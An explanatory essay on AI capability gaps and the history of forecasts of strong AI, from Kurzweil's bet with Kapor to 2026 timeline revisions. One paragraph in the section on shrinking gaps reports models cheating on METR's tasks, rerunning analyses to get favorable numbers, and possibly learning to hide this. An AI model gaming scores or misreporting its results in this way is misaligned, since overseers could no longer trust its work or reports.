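Unexplained puzzles test learning well because a player has to work out the rules by trying things. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark uses such puzzles. After each action, the model receives only a text version of the new screen and its current level number. Nobody tells the model how the scoring works. Its score is based on a comparison with a human baseline and is higher when it uses fewer actions.

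OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles with the benchmark's official software, and estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. When OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its products, the model's score rose to 38.3% and it wrote about a sixth as much text. One setting, retained reasoning, keeps what the model worked out on earlier turns. The other, compaction, condenses a long record so that the model can keep using it.

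The two settings closed almost three-quarters of the gap between the model's score and the average person's without changing the model's parameters, so much of what looked like an inability to learn was forgetting. A person who had to start reasoning from scratch after every move would also do badly. But OpenAI had an interest in finding settings that helped its model, and the puzzles were public, so the model might score lower on new ones.

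Keeping notes during a game is different from learning something permanently. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in 2025, and neither setting adds that ability. For example, in Epoch AI's research experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 knew nothing about a published technique because the paper was too recent for their training data. A human researcher could have read the paper in an afternoon and used the technique for the rest of a career. The models' successors knew about it because their developers had trained them on newer text.

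HAL was closer to a child in this respect than its far more capable successors are, because each correction changed the models it used in later conversations. Its successors can partly make up for this with notes. The operating system project lasted eight days, so the agents must have kept track of a good deal of earlier work, if only in the code itself. But software work is unusually well documented, so we can't infer from this project how an agent would manage after six months in an office where much of what matters was said in passing and never written down.

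### Shrinking gaps or a missing ability?

These failures may disappear as models improve, or they may have a common cause that more progress of the same kind won't fix.

Optimists can point to the many weaknesses that have already disappeared. Changing two settings tripled a score on unfamiliar puzzles. FrontierMath's hardest tier stayed difficult for models for only 14 months. A model that passes just 10.8% of tax tasks could still get most details right, and METR's staff noticed a clear improvement in test design within a year. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on several ambitious projects, including original academic research, and called the model "jagged AGI", meaning strong AI with uneven abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found the research interesting and useful. This is only one example, but it conflicts with the claim that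 models can't do such work at all.

If present AI is missing an ability, the best candidate is judging its own work without outside correction. This would explain why models do well at proofs but poorly at grading philosophical arguments, designing tests and running a research project on a budget. It would also explain why better knowledge helped so little in Epoch AI's experiment, where even models that had the answer failed to match it. Lasting memory is another candidate, possibly a related one, because people acquire judgment partly by remembering how earlier decisions turned out.

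However, a lack of judgment doesn't fully explain the misleading write-ups. Fable 5 identified its reruns as a search for favorable numbers but did them anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks also took considerable skill. These models could often distinguish good work from bad but had learned to pursue whatever earned a high score. Better training might correct this, or it might produce models that hide it better, a possibility METR raised about future systems.

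If the gaps are leftovers, performance on work that is hard to check should keep rising along with everything else, but if something is missing, it should lag further behind. Naam argues that this lag has already begun, since OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, especially if employees give agents harder work as the agents improve. METR's comparison over a year suggests the opposite, but it relies on a few tasks and the opinions of METR's staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish, because the lack of a quick and reliable check makes the work hard both for AI to learn and for people to score.

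## Assessments and forecasts of strong AI since 2000

People have been predicting for decades when the remaining gaps will close, but their forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. A forecaster can be right about one event and wrong by decades about another. For example, a machine might pass a Turing test long before it can do most jobs, and it might take over the research at an AI company before it can run a restaurant.

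### After Turing's deadline

Turing had allowed fifty years for a machine to play his five-minute game, but by 2000 none could. Some specialists were still optimistic. In *The Turing Test*, a review of the test's first 50 years, the cognitive scientist Robert French looked ahead to a world in which machines' cognitive capacities would be "vastly greater than they are now", though the forecast is undated and so cannot be proved wrong.

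*Return of the Imitation Game* (Michie, 2001) was more specific about what a machine would have to do. Michie, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker and later founded AI research at Edinburgh, saw an unexpected revival of the imitation game because businesses wanted programs that could chat. He argued that people have no time to construct reasoned arguments in ordinary chat, so they retrieve stock lines and rebuttals and assemble them "Lego-like on the fly". This is close to Wallace's view of small talk, and it fits virtual shop assistants such as IKEA's Anna. But Michie also described a strong version of the game, and he returned to Turing's plan for a child machine when discussing how a machine might get further.

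The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was confident that by 2029 researchers would have reverse-engineered the human brain and built an AI that could pass as human. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports this forecast and describes his "law of accelerating returns", according to which computing and other technologies improve exponentially. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his 2005 book, where he expected computers to pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s". He thought this would indicate intelligence indistinguishable from a person's, so his forecast for the Turing test was also a forecast for strong AI.

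### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, disagreed, and in 2002 he bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Kapor's main argument was that human experience includes a body, feelings and a personal history, and that a judge may ask about any of them. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on a school test or winning a quiz show, because those depend on stored facts, but he doubted that it could match human imagination. Kurzweil based his argument on exponential growth. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he expected scientists to use the results to write software that works like the brain.

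Both men had read about the Loebner contests, or at least they avoided most of their faults. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, one computer and three people whom the judges don't know. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours in all, according to the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* The computer has to meet two conditions:

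- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition is strict, because the computer could easily fail it by chance even if the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random.

Kurzweil has so far been strict about claims that would help his case. After the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil tried it, found it lacking and posted the transcript, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

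The language models' recent passes are much better evidence than Eugene's, but they don't settle the bet either. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes, which the interrogator split between two partners. Kapor and Kurzweil's judges have two hours with each candidate, long enough to teach it a new game or return to something it said at the start. For Kurzweil to win, someone must organize the 24 hours of interviews and a program must pass them by the end of 2029.

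Kurzweil's date now looks far more reasonable than it did in 2002, but his explanation of how machines would get there does not. Engineers got machines to converse by training them on text, without first reverse-engineering the brain. Kapor was right that a machine would master stored facts before other things, but interrogators found that questions about human experience were among the least useful for exposing a language model.

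### What researchers said in surveys

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the summer workshop that gave AI its name. About 120 participants answered a multiple-choice question about when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of them, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never", so the median answer was later than 2056.

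The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom got a much earlier date in 2012 and 2013, but they asked about an easier event, when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, including 72 who had attended conferences on strong AI and presumably thought it worth working on. Among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050. Because the event and the respondents were different, the earlier date is almost no evidence that researchers had become more optimistic since Dartmouth.

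AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, asked the same questions in three surveys, which makes its surveys more useful. It wrote to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It asked some respondents, chosen at random, when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked the rest when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The table gives the year in which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

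| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 14 years earlier, an average of two years per calendar year. The remaining wait fell from 45 years to 24, or about three years annually, and would reach zero in 2031 if that rate continued. However, the date moved only one year in the first six years, then 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The date for occupations moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, which looks more like noise and surprise than a steady reassessment.

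*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the 2047 figure came from 1,714 people, who put the chance of reaching this point by 2027 at 10%. Individual answers varied widely, with the middle half of respondents in 2023 giving median dates from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

The gap between the two columns is stranger than the changes within them. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" delayed the forecast date by 77 years in 2016 and by 69 in 2023. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task can also do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

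One likely cause is the wording. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon or a head teacher, who has responsibilities and years of experience. The order of the questions probably mattered too. People in the occupation group first gave dates for particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had already thought of a hard case when they gave a date for all jobs. The answer format also matters, since people give later dates when they estimate the chance of an event within 10, 20 or 50 years than when they name the year in which the chance reaches 50%.

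So most of these researchers had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked. Averaging thousands of such answers reduces random error, but it can't remove an effect of the question's wording that shifts all the answers in the same direction.

### Would more of the same be enough?

In 2025, a panel appointed by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. It asked whether scaling up current AI approaches, by using larger models and more data and computing power, would yield strong AI. About 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely.

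That answer is compatible with almost any date. Someone who gives it might expect strong AI in 2030 if they think researchers will find the missing method by then, or in 2100 if they think the search will take longer. The answer is also hard to score, because developers have since made models much better by training them with reinforcement learning, letting them reason for longer and running them as agents. A respondent could count all of this as scaling or as the new method they had thought was missing.

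The panel's question at least separates two disagreements that a forecast date combines. Some people expect strong AI late because they think progress with current methods will slow down, while others expect that progress to continue but don't think it will lead to strong AI.

### Dates given in the spring of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). It defines strong AI as a commercially available system that, in every occupation that is not mainly physical, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, the median expert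 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050.

People may quote the second figure without its condition. An 80% chance that it happens at all, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives an overall chance of only 40% by 2050. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

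Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047, which implies a probability of about 40% by that year. *Futures of Intelligence* reports that an earlier panel of 43 superforecasters did not expect the probability to reach 40% until 2070. The definitions differ, but a 23-year shift is large for a group known for caution.

One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts soon looked too low. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task a model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The best model could manage 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for December was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

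### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has revised its forecasts several times. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved his dates both later and earlier. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the same group, gives his median as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August, and 2030 by November. FutureSearch, a forecasting company with later dates, observed that he and his co-authors had moved toward its dates during 2025 and then "snapped back". In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would choose over all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change.

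Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers in the world. Their dates for it assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. This goes beyond strong AI, which only has to match people.

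Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what you get by taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

In August, the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

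A result that surprising may mean the model was wrong, but it also gives reason to doubt the measurement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The same calculation with 1.4 gives an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.3. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

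Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several simpler methods. For example, they extended the trends in how much research Anthropic had automated and in how much faster its staff said AI made their work. Most of these methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, while the trend in staff reports gave mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods draw on overlapping data, much of it from one company, and several extend a short trend linearly or exponentially.

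Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, links the new forecasts to the same development, AI that speeds up AI research and might start a runaway loop. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but not by as much. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He also thought that much of the evidence had been available for months.

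### Mathematics as a preview

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that models were less useful than they seemed because they could not learn on the job.

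Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel conceded that models had not shown they could ask deep questions or open up new fields, but he thinks that matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe produces a better model, which a system can find out by trying a great many recipes.

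The argument has merit, but a training run is a much slower and noisier check than a proof checker, as Epoch AI's experiment showed. Patel's forecast depends on how much of AI research can avoid that problem. He cites Anthropic figures in which Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is a startling rise, but Anthropic probably started with the work that was easiest to hand over.

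In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like what Patel had described. Patel agrees that current models can't automate all white-collar work, but he expects AI research to be automated first and to supply the abilities that other jobs require.

### Why Erdil says 2040

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagree about whether it would do so quickly. Patel (2026) recorded their discussion in late November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

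Erdil doubts the idea of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, a company's computing power and data stay fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to produce still better AI, and this loop continues for many rounds before it dies out. Everyone agrees that such a loop can start, but not on whether each round takes less time than the one before.

Small differences here have huge consequences. Suppose that AI's efficiency has to double ten times, and that the first doubling takes a year.

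- If each doubling takes 70% as long as the last, because better AI does the research faster, all ten take a little over three years.
- If each takes 30% longer than the last, because good ideas get harder to find and experiments have to wait for scarce computers, all ten take almost 43 years.

METR's report is evidence that progress has sped up so far, but it can't show what would happen over ten doublings. Erdil thinks the available evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in the loop. Kokotajlo replied that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, would probably disappear once AI had fully automated the research.

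### Who was early and who was late

The forecasts of strong AI that have already failed, such as those by Turing and HAL's makers, mostly gave dates that were too early. But this record is biased, because forecasts with later dates, such as 2060, have not yet had time to fail.

Forecasts of particular achievements allow a fairer comparison because many of the predicted dates have passed. The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 did well at first. *Through a Glass Darkly*, a later review in Asterisk, found that six of their milestones came sooner than they had expected and six came later. They had predicted that AI could win the World Series of Poker by 2019, and it reached that standard that year.

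More recently, most people have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If these leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that they have the best view of the next generation of models but don't make clear what they mean by strong AI. They also have products to sell and investors to persuade.

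Like the company leaders, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. That is a respectable result for a scenario that many readers had considered wild. At 65%, the rapid takeoff they had described for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

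The forecaster who predicted the fastest benchmark progress does not necessarily have the best date for strong AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people with early dates tended to expect higher scores. But two people who expect the same scores can still give very different dates if one of them thinks benchmarks reveal little about real work. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Erdil. The recent record therefore counts against late dates that were based on slow progress at measurable tasks, but hardly against Erdil's.

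Median dates are also imprecise predictions. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030, but his 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. His central estimates have since moved by years because of a few months' evidence, and they could move again. Even the outcome will be weaker evidence of who judged better than people expect. If no superhuman AI arrives before 2029, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance will have assigned 80% to what happened, and one who gave it 55% will have assigned 45%. That is some evidence in favor of the first forecaster, but one such result can't show which of them to trust.

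More frequent and more specific predictions would help, and Kokotajlo and Erdil made some for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online store for PC games, and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.
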